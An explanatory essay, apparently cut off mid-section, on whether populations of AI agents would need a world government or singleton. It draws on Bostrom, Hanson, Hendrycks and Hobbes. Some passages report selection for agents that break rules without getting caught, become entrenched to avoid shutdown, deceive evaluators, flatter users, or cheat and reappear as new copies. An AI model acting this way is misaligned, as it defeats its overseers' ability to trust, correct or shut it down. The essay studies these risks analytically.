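# Would a society of AI agents need a world government, and what would it cost in privacy and freedom?

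## The problem of governing many AI agents, and what "world government" means

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world with little supervision. Companies run many such agents, and agents with different owners have started to trade and negotiate with one another. Because their owners want different things, the agents may compete in ways that hurt everyone, including themselves. Some writers conclude that only a single worldwide authority could restrain that competition. Others consider such an authority more dangerous than the competition and would rely on agreements, rival centres of power or good defences.

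People had a version of this argument about kings and states long before computers. Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that peace needed one monarch above all other rulers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces the idea from Dante to the present and sorts the objections into three kinds: that nobody could establish a world government, that it would be bad, and that it is unnecessary.

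### What a society of AI agents is

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text to produce more of it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes the loop that makes such a model an agent. The system plans how to make progress on a task, acts with its available tools, observes the result, and repeats. A model that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense.

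A large group of agents is not necessarily a society. In September 2026 a system of agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the answer had about 10,000 agents running at once, and work on the problem took 2.7 million messages between agents. But all the agents had the same owner and the same task, so governing them was a matter of management.

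Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a much smaller experiment that comes closer. For a week, 69 agents traded in a market, each for a different employee of the company and with a budget of $100. They made 186 deals for real belongings, worth a little over $4,000 in total, and no human intervened once trading began. The agents represented people with competing interests, since buyers wanted lower prices than sellers did.

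Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, propose four properties a population needs to count as a society: individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and enough scale and sustained contact to produce patterns that no single agent explains. They hold that no existing population has all four. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has the scale, but outsiders cannot tell how much its human users steer what the agents post. Requiring shared rules also assumes part of the answer to whether a society of AI agents needs a government. A looser definition is therefore more useful here: a large population of agents, with different owners or goals, that trade, compete and cooperate, with or without common rules.

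The infrastructure for such a population already exists. A2A is an open technical standard that lets one company's agent find another company's agent and give it a task. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that its backers grew from just over 50 organisations to more than 150 in a year. They include direct competitors. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) gives an everyday example: the Chinese messaging app WeChat is connecting to phone makers' built-in assistants so that a user can ask the assistant to place a call through the app.

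It is harder to establish how many agents deal with strangers, and large counts deserve suspicion. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public blockchain registry where anyone can list an agent. Almost all the entries were empty or mass-produced from templates, and only 0.9% were classed as genuine, active agents. Computing capacity is perhaps a more reliable guide to the trend. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year.

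Who can do anything about a failure depends on whose agents are interacting. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the first, a single organisation can change or stop every agent involved. In the second, several organisations accept a common set of rules. The third is the open internet, where no central authority exists. For now, the companies that build the agents write much of the rules themselves. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* reports that Anthropic, for example, is preparing norms for how its agents should bargain with those of its rivals.

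### Ten agents and a shortcut

Suppose ten agents share a message channel, and any of them can get ahead by flooding it. Flooding gains an agent 10 points but slows the channel, which takes 2 points from each of the ten, including the flooder. An agent therefore gains a net 8 points by flooding. But if all ten do it, each gains 10 points and loses 20, ending up 10 points worse off than if none had. Lee and colleagues expect roughly this kind of trouble when a turn-taking rule that suits a few agents is applied to a large population.

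| Agents that flood | Result for each flooder | Result for each agent that holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | −2 |
| 5 | 0 | −10 |
| 9 | −8 | −18 |
| 10 | −10 | – |

In every row, an agent gains 8 by switching. Even the last agent to hold back improves from minus 18 to minus 10 by joining in, so when each agent does what is best for itself, the group ends up with the worst total. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines this kind of situation, a collective action problem, as one in which one party gets the whole benefit of an act while a group bears at least some of the cost, so selfish parties do it more than is good for the group.

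If an authority imposes a penalty F on flooding and catches each flooder with probability p, the expected loss is p × F, and flooding stops being worthwhile once that exceeds 8. In principle, a big penalty can make up for poor detection. A fine of 80 would deter flooding even if the chance of detection were only a little above one in ten. In practice, an agent can lose only so much. It may hold little money, and its owner may not care about losing one copy among thousands. If the most an agent can lose is 16, the authority has to catch it more than half the time. If the most it can lose is 8, no penalty works, since even certain detection only cancels the gain. This assumes that agents care only about expected gains and losses. An agent that disliked cheating would need less deterrence, and one that overestimated its chances of escape would need more.

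The arithmetic is the same whether a state, the firm that owns the channel, or the ten agents themselves collect the fine. The agents together lose 100 when everyone floods the channel, so a good deal of policing could be worthwhile for them, though each would rather leave it to the other nine. Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons", which made such problems famous, assumed that only the state could solve them, by managing the resource or enforcing property rights in it. As Assadi recounts, Elinor Ostrom later documented fishers and farmers who solved them with their own rules.

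The pressure for a *worldwide* authority comes mostly from incomplete coverage. Suppose an authority binds five of the ten agents and the other five flood freely. Each law-abiding agent loses 2 to each of the five outsiders and ends at minus 10, the same as with no authority, while each outsider ends at zero. An authority over fewer than half the agents leaves its own members worse off than anarchy would. Above half, members do better than under anarchy, but they still finish 10 behind every outsider in every round. The example favours a worldwide authority by assuming that the harm reaches all ten agents equally. Many real harms fall mainly on neighbours, and for those a local authority may be enough.

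### World government and the singleton

The German sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of legitimate physical violence within a particular territory". Others may use force only as far as the state permits. Assadi defines a world government as one whose monopoly covers all of human civilisation, including any settlements in space, rather than a particular territory. No existing body comes near this. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help from a country that it believes is building nuclear weapons, but it cannot make the country stop. Assadi writes that if global institutions could enforce their decisions directly, they would be a world government. Against AI agents, force would mostly mean switching them off, barring them from computers or seizing what they hold, backed by ordinary police power over the people who own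 the machines.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) offers a broader term, "singleton", for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) whose plans nothing else could threaten or thwart. Bostrom uses the word "agency" broadly enough to include a set of basic values shared by all advanced cultures, together with the people who hold them. He also imagines a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents follow the code and can check on one another, the rest do better by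 joining, so the code may spread to everyone. If it is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the world, it is a singleton even without a ruler, capital or staff. A permanent alliance would also be a singleton if it acted as one and no member or outsider could break it. A singleton could still contain a great variety of agents pursuing their own aims, as a liberal democracy does.

Bostrom treats world government as one type of singleton among many. That is typically right, but a world government requires a legitimate monopoly on force, while a singleton requires control that no one can challenge, so either can exist without the other.

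Loose confederations are hard to classify. Assadi admits that he cannot tell whether Weber's definition makes the United States under the Articles of Confederation (1781–1789) one state or many. A similar worldwide body might be a weak world government or merely a strong treaty. Either way, it would be a poor candidate for a singleton. The Congress of the Confederation could not levy taxes and had to ask the states for money, and a body that depends on its members in this way does not control the major features of its domain.

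A machine that enforces only a few rules raises the opposite difficulty. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that guarantees security, or some other minimal condition, and otherwise stays out of sight, so that people hardly notice it. It is a singleton if nothing can challenge it, but it is doubtful whether it is a government. Countries would keep their own courts, police forces and perhaps armies, and it is hard to see how a power that most people had never noticed could be *legitimate*.

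A world government could be obeyed by every state and still be unable to control some AI agents. Bostrom points out that a government of the whole Earth is not a singleton if independent space colonies lie within reach of it. Agents running on hidden computers could be in a similar position to those colonies. A parliament of all nations might hold the only legitimate right to use force anywhere and still be unable to stop a population of agents from growing strong enough to defy it. Without that control, its legal authority would do little to restrain them.

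### Authority over agents and authority made of agents

An authority *over* AI agents might be entirely human, with inspectors, courts and the power to shut down computers. With an authority *made of* AI agents, the agents would enforce the rules themselves, as with the machine singleton. Many arrangements fall between these two. Assadi considers a civilisation in which very capable AI systems make the most important decisions and enforce the laws. He would still count this as humanity choosing its future if some group of humans had decided the systems' goals. This is a weak condition, since that group could be a military junta.

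The distinction affects who is under the authority as well as who runs it. Each agent in the Anthropic market acted for a person, so a fine on the agent would have been a fine on its owner, and anyone reading the agent's messages would have learned what the owner wanted and how much the owner would pay. A human authority meant to govern only software would therefore also govern people. So would an authority made of agents, which would raise the further question of whether those people could ever overrule it.

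### Sufficient, best available, or necessary

Someone who favours a single authority may mean that it would be enough to solve the problem, that it is the best available option, or that nothing else could work. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

The easiest claim to doubt is that a single authority would be *sufficient*. An authority with no rival anywhere might catch just two flooders in five. With losses capped at 16, the expected penalty would be 6.4, and all ten agents would keep flooding. An authority might also be able to stop the harm but choose not to. Assadi grants that a world government would make it possible to avoid a future shaped by competition but would not guarantee that anyone does.

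Whether a single authority is the *best available* option depends on its drawbacks and on which alternatives people could actually build. The drawbacks include the surveillance that enforcement needs and the danger, which Bostrom acknowledges, that one bad authority would ruin a whole civilisation at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Immanuel Kant regarded a world republic as the ideal but thought it unattainable in the conditions of his day, so he recommended a federation of free states with no state-like power above them. A single authority could be the best of several workable options. Even if it were the only one that worked, it would not be worth having if the competition it prevented would have done less damage than the authority itself.

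The claim that a single authority is *necessary* is the most ambitious, because one workable alternative would refute it. Assadi names two possible alternatives. Under strong multilateral coordination, several independent powers bind one another with no ruler above them. Under strong defensive advantage, holding what one has is so much easier than taking it that a community can ignore what its rivals do. Assadi finds it hard to see how competition could fail to settle the future without a single authority or either alternative, but this is a much weaker claim than that the world needs a single authority. Bostrom is also careful, writing that some coordination problems "may be unsolvable" while many independent powers share the top level, including a population's slow evolution, under competition, towards a world that nobody would want.

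## The argument that only a single authority could restrain competition

The fullest argument that nothing less than a single authority would work comes from an essay about evolution. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, was answering people who trust evolution to keep producing good things because it has already produced minds and culture. He was thinking mainly of digital minds, which could be AI systems or computer copies of human brains. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

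1. Digital minds can copy themselves almost instantly and change quickly, so the types that gain resources or make copies fastest soon dominate the population.
2. Those types may lack what people value, such as consciousness, friendship or play.
3. Nobody can reliably prevent such types from arising.
4. The remaining option is to change the conditions of success, through taxes, subsidies or bans, so that valued types do well.
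5. A local power that does this gives up some growth, and rivals that do not will outgrow it.
6. So only a power without rivals, a singleton, can do it for long.

Bostrom sees no strong reason to think either that evolution will go badly by default or that it won't. He claims that if it does, only a singleton could change the outcome. Even if he is right, the argument leaves open what kind of authority it supports, since a singleton need not be a world government.

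### What evolution might remove

"The Mindless Outsourcers" illustrates the danger of unrestrained competition. In the story, people upload themselves, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a program. The uploads can then hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, their talking and eventually their decision-making. An upload that insists on doing its own thinking may enjoy it, but it loses ground to uploads that buy the service. The result could be a rich and intricate society with no conscious beings to benefit from it.

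In the "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, minds remain conscious but lose much of what makes consciousness worth having. Perhaps the activity that earns the most resources will be endless drudgery, aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Minds that take time for music or friendship would then fall behind those that only work. Bostrom calls the minds that lose in these scenarios "eudaemonic agents", meaning minds that stay conscious and keep interests beyond work.

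Living standards have risen for two centuries without population control, which seems to be evidence against this argument. Bostrom's explanation is that most people don't want as many children as possible, and that children take a long time to arrive and grow up. A digital mind could copy itself immediately, and the copy would already be an adult, so the population might double in days. A welfare scheme that guaranteed every copy an income and allowed unlimited copying would quickly go bankrupt, even if the economy were growing extremely fast.

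More hopefully, play might survive because it is useful. A peacock's extravagant tail signals fitness because only a fit bird can sustain one, and perhaps jokes and poetry advertise a good mind in the same way. But lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches, and if an auditor could inspect a digital mind directly, showing off might waste resources.

### Taxes instead of prevention

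It may be hard for everyone to avoid creating the wrong kind of mind. Error-correcting codes can make digital copies practically perfect, but minds also learn, enhance themselves and combine with other minds, and their designers may not foresee the results. Ruling out every bad result might require a static society without experiments, which Bostrom also considers undesirable. Besides, some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if that made them more successful, and he sees no way to remove them from the population that is both practical and ethical.

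The remaining option is to change which kinds of mind succeed. A ban on outsourcing would be crude, because outsourcing is often the most efficient way to get work done, so Bostrom prefers to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic minds. The policy could leave many mindless systems alone, since an unfeeling robot that produces wealth for others is welcome. It would only have to restrain systems that leave eudaemonic minds fewer ways to make a living.

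People who value eudaemonic minds could in principle pay for them without any policy. But a single person's contribution hardly affects whether happy minds exist in the distant future, so each person leaves it to everyone else. More productive minds might also steal from the rest or influence governments to pass laws in their own favour. And some eudaemonic minds will change their preferences or have descendants with different ones.

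### Two percentage points of growth

One country could adopt the tax by itself. Suppose two countries start with equal resources. The first lets its digital minds pursue the fastest growth, and its resources grow 10% a period. The second taxes its digital minds to support eudaemonic life, and its resources grow 8%.

| Periods | Slower power's holdings | Faster power's holdings | Slower power's share |
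|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 47 | 117 | 29% |
| 100 | 2,200 | 13,800 | 14% |
| 250 | 227 million | 22.3 billion | 1% |

The slower power never loses anything. It ends up 227 million times richer than it began, and almost irrelevant.

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which a type can be "outcompeted". In the ordinary biological sense, its rivals take its resources until it dies out. In the other sense, it survives, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but makes up an ever smaller part of the whole. The table shows only a shrinking share. Extinction requires the further assumption that the faster power can seize what the slower one holds. With about 98 times the resources, it might well be able to, but that depends on how much of those resources conquest would take.

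Bostrom thinks a shrinking share would be a disaster even without conquest, because the faster-growing types would use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives. A community that mainly wants to be left alone may disagree with this value judgement.

This argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the valued policy slows growth. If contented minds were the most productive ones, the gap would disappear, and Bostrom accepts that a local power could keep any policy that also maximised its productivity. The second is that growth continues long enough to make the slower power irrelevant. If the two powers together had room to grow only a thousandfold, they would fill it after about 78 periods, and the slower one would still hold about 19%, a substantial share though much less than half.

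Competition could also change a power's policy before its share declined. A power that foresaw its own marginalisation might drop the tax while its share was still close to half.

### A race for unclaimed space

The economist Robin Hanson had already modelled an extreme version of this competition in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. In his model, colonists spread from star to star. A colony lands at an "oasis", such as a star, grows there for a while and then launches "seeds" to other oases. Many seeds die on the way.

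Suppose a colony launches N seeds, and A seeds must set out for one to survive. Each colony at the frontier then leaves N/A successors. If this is more than one, some colonists could launch slightly earlier or aim slightly farther and pull ahead of everyone else while still leaving at least one successor each. Their descendants become the new frontier, and some of them can pull ahead in the same way. The process settles only when N/A equals one. If one seed in a thousand survives the trip, a frontier colony then launches a thousand seeds and leaves a single successor, having given up all its spare growth to move faster.

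Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. This can happen without any colony attacking another, because a community with better plans for a star loses out by arriving second.

The model works only if colonists have varied or changeable values, colonies can choose their own strategies, and nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases. The last assumption is reasonable for seeds travelling at a good fraction of the speed of light, but it rules out the most obvious remedy. Hanson leaves property rights and coordination among colonies for later work. In a mailing-list post, Hanson (2003) concluded that without "a unified control over the universe", nobody can take over evolution in the long run. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants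 coordinate during a crucial era.

The number of generations the race lasts also matters. *Space races*, a study of rapid settlement, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection has many generations to act on, while long-distance settlement takes few. However, the study notes that its own long-distance model was not optimised for speed, so competition might push settlers towards different strategies.

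### Selection for selfish AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) moves the argument from uploads and starships closer to a market of AI agents. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI agents can meet all three, because companies build different agents for different purposes, developers base new versions on old ones, and users adopt some agents more than others.

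The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts, the covariance of the trait with relative reproductive success and the average change that occurs in copying. Suppose half of all agents are reckless, and each reckless agent leaves 1.2 copies for every copy that a cautious one leaves. After one round, the reckless share is 0.6/1.1, or about 54.5%. If developers then repaired one in every twelve reckless copies, the share would return to exactly 50%. Deliberate correction can therefore offset selection, provided that somebody keeps correcting.

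Hendrycks predicts that selection will favour selfish agents, meaning those that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. An agent told not to *get caught* breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, and will sometimes do better. An agent entangled in a company's daily operations is also more likely to last than one that works in isolation, because the company will hesitate to switch it off.

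Evolution has also produced cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether it would protect people. Trading favours works only while humans have something to offer. Favouring relatives would make AI systems loyal to one another. Groups that include humans would lose to groups without them once humans stopped contributing. Intelligent agents might discover morality, but he points out that this would protect people only if moral truths exist, those truths are good for humans, and the agents act on them.

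He allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition, but he does not conclude that only a singleton could help. He also proposes better training objectives, internal restraints on agents, regulation, and an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AI agents that would police the rest.

### Who chooses the traits of AI systems?

The most direct objection is that people breed AI systems. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, argue that intelligent planners do the selecting, and may well select for docility and obedience. If they do, even ruthless competition between firms need not produce selfish machines. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that because developers select AI for usefulness, it should become submissive and flattering, the opposite of selfish. It expects the danger to be flattery that confirms people in unrealistic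 or unhealthy beliefs. Hendrycks treats flattery as an example of his own point, since an agent can spread by *appearing* useful.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, separate "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the environment. According to the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, their work implies that evolving AI could be dangerous without being more intelligent than humans. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that AI wants "nothing much". But Boudry and Friederich also accept that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies, and Boudry repeats the warning in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). They disagree with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry about how likely humans are to lose control of reproduction.

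A recent experiment suggests that keeping control is not enough. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to populations of twenty agents that ran on the same Claude model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When one went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was a reworded copy of one from the five most profitable survivors.

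One market charged agents 500 for each wrong answer, while the other charged nothing for mistakes but 1 for each token (a word or part of a word) of output. Agents started with 37% accuracy and used a little over 300 tokens per problem, so in either market the average agent lost more than 200 a round and faced bankruptcy within about five rounds.

After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen to 94% when mistakes cost money and fallen to 10% when tokens cost money. It fell because the surviving prompts told agents to skip the working, which the model needs to get the sum right. No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback. With random replacement and no payments, accuracy drifted from 38% to 67%, a change that Pilgrim and colleagues could not distinguish from chance with ten runs. Rewording prompts therefore did not by itself cause the fall to 10%.

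Nobody deliberately selected for wrong answers. The researchers set up the replacement process to resemble owners who try out different agents, drop the unprofitable ones and copy the rest. Such owners are breeders, but they could still end up with a trait that none of them wanted. The experiment was simple, though. The agents never dealt with one another, the task was artificial, and any customer who checked the answers would have noticed the problem. It demonstrates that selection under human control can produce unwanted traits, but it doesn't show selfish agents escaping that control.

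The same result bears on Bostrom's remedy. Changing the payment rule quickly steered the population, so taxes and subsidies on AI agents might work. But putting a price on one trait also changed another. An authority with no rivals could make this mistake, and it would have no competitors with better results to learn from.

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models AI systems that design their successors while humans decide how much computing power each design gets. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, but a redesigned AI system may share little with its parent, so Harris represents the process as a branching tree in which no lineage returns to an earlier design. In this model success need not increase, because each program in a lineage could design a slightly worse successor. But if success has an upper limit, and every program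 has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of equivalent copies, the population concentrates on the most successful design it can reach.

Harris proves that if a program gains resources both by being capable and by deceiving its human evaluators, and the two gains add together, evolution will select for both. He suggests allocating resources by performance on an objective task instead of human judgement. That would help against deception, but objectivity is not enough, since the number of tokens in the arithmetic market was objective too. The criterion also has to cover everything people care about. Harris's model leaves out communication between AI systems and changes in human behaviour, so we can learn little from it about agents that might organise to change the criterion.

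Other models differ on whether helpful behaviour would last. In the simulations of *Interactive Alignment* (2026), simple altruism towards humans disappears rapidly as mutants that give humans less take over. A rule against trading with selfish partners preserves it for longer, but it eventually collapses more steeply. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds conditions in which selection favours a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either would alone. In other conditions, selection favours no helpful behaviour. Both results depend on assumptions about how humans and AI systems affect one another's growth, and nobody has yet measured those effects in a real population.

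### How fast selection works

Selection could be real but too slow to matter. If the slower power in the table grew 9.99% a period instead of 8%, its share would take more than 50,000 periods to fall to 1%. Much else could change in that time, and the powers could decide to stop competing.

Modern life gives some support to this objection. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make their economies less competitive. No one has conquered these countries as a result. But he thinks inefficient choices may be unusually easy to survive at present, because most societies live far above subsistence and technology changes too rapidly for any set of practices to stay advantageous long enough to take over. If growth and invention slow down, selection will have time to spread the most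 competitive practices.

Selection among AI agents may not need much time. Hendrycks points out that the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and that many generations of software could pass in minutes. In the token market of Pilgrim and colleagues, the entire population descended from a single founder within 25 rounds in eight runs out of ten, which never happened when replacement was random. However, selection in that market was unusually harsh because most agents were heading for bankruptcy from the start. Fast copying also helps an agent only if it can get computers to run the copies on, and for now people decide who gets those.

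### Three remedies

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. A world government could prevent one by banning practices that help those who adopt them compete but lead to outcomes people don't want. Strong multilateral coordination or strong defensive advantage could each, in principle, prevent one too, so even if competition would otherwise lead to a bad future, a single authority is not necessarily the only way to stop it.

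Coordination is a weaker counterexample to Bostrom than it seems. He counts an unbreakable alliance as a singleton, so agreements strong enough to control evolution permanently would arguably confirm his conclusion. He imagines a general war among digital minds ending in such an alliance. If minds could bind themselves to it permanently, eudaemonic members of the winning side might be safe forever. He considers war a costly and risky route to a singleton and would prefer to avoid it. Agreements strong enough to control evolution would still refute the claim that the world needs a world government, but whether independent powers could make them is a separate problem.

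Defensive advantage is harder to reconcile with Bostrom's argument. Assadi's example is the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on remote islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from good land on the major continents, but for a long time they lacked the ships to reach the islands. Until navigation improved, distance protected the Andamanese, so they didn't have to outproduce the farmers or reach an agreement with them.

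Something similar could happen in space. Assadi mentions that the geometry or physics of space might favour defenders, and that the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies beyond each other's reach over tens of billions of years. Nobody knows whether mature technology will favour defence or attack. For software agents in the nearer future, the equivalent would be computers that are much easier to secure than to break into.

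Defence protects the resources a community already has but doesn't help it claim new ones. It would therefore prevent extinction, but not the shrinking share of resources that Bostrom also fears or Hanson's race to the next star. Assadi describes a partial answer, in which a community competes as hard as everyone else until its holdings are secure, then turns to what it really values. It would lose very little by waiting. But this demands great patience, and the community has to make sure that it still wants something different after ages of behaving like its rivals.

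A world government would also have to last. One that broke up into rival states after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time the Earth can still support life.

### Putting a number on it

Assadi turns the three remedies into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given no world government and no strong coordination)

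With the illustrative values 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, this comes to 0.21. It is a lower bound because a remedy can exist and still fail.

The conditions after "given" are easy to neglect. States that could not agree on a common government may also be bad at keeping treaties, so coordination could be less likely after that failure. Someone who ignored this and used 0.5 instead of 0.7 would get 0.15.

Assadi's main point is that dismissing the danger takes a lot of confidence, and he does not argue for any particular figure. If each remedy has an 80% chance of working, even if the earlier ones have failed, the bound falls to 0.8%. At 50% each, it is 12.5%. The calculation also assumes that humanity survives long enough to have an evolutionary future. A 10% chance that extinction or an AI takeover came first would lower 0.21 to about 0.19.

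The bound depends on the premise that competition will decide the future if all three remedies are missing. But competition might happen to lead to a future that most people would have chosen anyway, and any chance of that lowers the figure.

On the same illustrative numbers, if no world government exists, the chance that both alternatives are also missing is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. At least one alternative would therefore be present about two times in three, which weakens the case for world government. A world government would still seem to protect against a serious risk, but it would be worth having only if that protection justified the loss of privacy and freedom.

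### Whether an unchosen future would be bad

An evolutionary future is not bad by definition. Assadi points out that evolutionary processes largely produced today's world, which contains many good things, and that writers disagree about what life in such a future would be like. Farming spread through competition, and most people now alive are distant descendants of early farmers.

Bostrom argues that evolution's record of progress is, on its own, little evidence of what comes next, because people would see the same record whether evolution was reliable or they had been very lucky. Suppose that life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began, before intelligent beings evolved. Those who evolved on the remaining planets would all look back on an unbroken record of progress.

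This removes one reason for optimism, but it isn't a reason to expect a bad future. Assadi adds that being good and being competitive are different properties, and that it would be strange if they always went together. If the best possible futures are enormously better than decent ones, even a pleasant future shaped by evolution could be a great loss compared with what people might have chosen. That argument persuades only those who measure the future against the best it could have been. Someone who asks whether life will be worth living may accept a future nobody chose, and will want evidence of real misery before giving anyone unrivalled power to prevent it.

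The attempt at prevention might also fail. Assadi observes that if competition is as powerful as the argument requires, people should doubt their ability to redirect it by making good decisions. Moving towards a world government also raises the risk of a global tyranny, which could last longer than any local one because there would be no outside world to compare it with. Bostrom separates the question of what to promote now from the question of whether a singleton is ultimately the only remedy. Assadi thinks that promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising than promoting world government.

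## Hobbes's argument for a sovereign, applied to AI agents

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued for a single authority by imagining people with no government and asking what each would sensibly do to stay alive. The same reasoning might apply to AI agents if they resemble those people in the ways his argument depends on.

### From equality to a sovereign

In the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, Hobbes starts by claiming that people are roughly equal, by which he mainly means that everyone is vulnerable. The weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or with the help of others in the same danger. People with similar abilities have similar hopes of getting what they want, so when two of them want something that only one can have, they become enemies.

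Distrust makes the competition worse. Anyone who plants a field must expect others to band together to take it, and perhaps to kill the farmer. The safest course is to strike first and keep subduing people until nobody left is strong enough to be a threat. Even those who would be happy with little must do this, because some people enjoy conquest and will eventually overrun anyone who only defends. Hobbes adds a third cause of quarrel, glory, which makes people fight over a smile or a difference of opinion.

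The result is a war of everyone against everyone. Hobbes counts a lasting danger of fighting as war, even when nobody is fighting, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. As long as the danger lasts, nobody can count on keeping what they produce, so there is no farming, building or trade, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". He reminds doubtful readers that they lock their doors at night even in a country with laws and armed officers.

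An agreement to stop fighting would not help by itself. As Hobbes explains in *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, whoever keeps such an agreement first has no assurance that the other side will keep it too, and may be handing an enemy the advantage. A power that can compel both sides removes the reason for this fear. According to the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, the punishment must be severe enough that people expect to lose more from it than they would gain by breaking their word. The penalty for flooding the message channel had to meet the same condition.

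*Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth* gives the last step of the argument. A small alliance gives little security, because a few extra fighters on the other side can decide the result. A large one fails if its members all follow their own judgement, and an alliance formed for one war tends to break up after the victory. Hobbes concludes that everyone must hand their power to one person or one assembly, each on condition that the others do the same. The sovereign then acts in everyone's name and with their combined strength. Hobbes also recognises that a conqueror can become sovereign by sparing the defeated in return for obedience.

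### Which premises hold for AI agents

Most AI agents today are not in Hobbes's natural condition, because their owners live under governments. If a shopping agent cheats a supplier, the supplier can sue the agent's owner. Hobbes's argument for a sovereign applies better to agents whose owners are beyond the reach of any court, and best to agents that nobody controls.

Even for those agents, the premise of *equality* is doubtful. One agent may run on a laptop and another in a data centre, and a rich agent can buy more computers and run more copies of itself. Hobbes considered people equal because even the weakest could kill the strongest, but an agent with backups survives until somebody destroys or seizes every copy.

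Hobbes gives two answers to people who think themselves superior. First, without a government, people can find out who is stronger only by fighting. Second, people who *believe* they are equal will make peace only on equal terms, so everyone should treat them as equals even if they are not. Both answers are weaker for AI agents. Computing capacity is easier to measure than courage or cunning, and an agent that knows it would win has little reason to accept equal terms, since it could become sovereign by conquest. Hobbes's argument therefore still leads to a sovereign when agents are very unequal, but the weaker agents are less likely to have any say in the terms.

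*Competition* carries over more easily. Agents need computers, electricity and money, and their owners often want the same customers. Glory probably doesn't carry over, since a purchasing agent has no obvious reason to fight over an insult. But competition and distrust are enough for Hobbes's argument.

*Distrust* might be easier to overcome in machines than in people. An inspector can read an agent's instructions and, to some extent, study how the model works. If two agents could each verify that the other would not attack, neither would need to strike first. But Hendrycks doubts that inspection will always succeed. The networks may remain too complex for people to understand, and an agent that sincerely believed a dangerous plan was safe could pass a perfect test of honesty. Owners also have good reasons to hide their agents' instructions from competitors, and an inspector who has examined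 one copy knows little about what other copies are doing.

Hobbes's claim that *agreements are futile without force* is also weaker for AI agents, because they can use smart contracts, programs that hold a payment and release it automatically once a condition is met. Hobbes himself thought it was usually unwise to break a promise once the other side had done its part, because nobody can survive alone in a state of war and no alliance will knowingly accept a cheat. His reasoning fails for an agent powerful enough to do without allies, and for one that can cheat, disappear and return as a new copy under another name.

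*Punishment* works differently too. Hobbes relies heavily on the fear of death and thinks nobody can validly promise not to resist being killed. An agent with a recent backup might lose only a few minutes' work if somebody switched it off. That could make shutdown acceptable as a routine penalty, but also weak. A sovereign would have to take something the agent could not restore, such as its money or its computers, or punish its owner.

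Finally, agents could *transfer their power* more completely than people can. A human sovereign depends on soldiers who might refuse an order. An agent could hand over its passwords and control of its computers, which the sovereign could then use whether or not the agent obeyed. A sovereign over AI agents could therefore be much stronger than the one Hobbes imagined, and much harder to remove.

### Why Hobbes put no sovereign above kings

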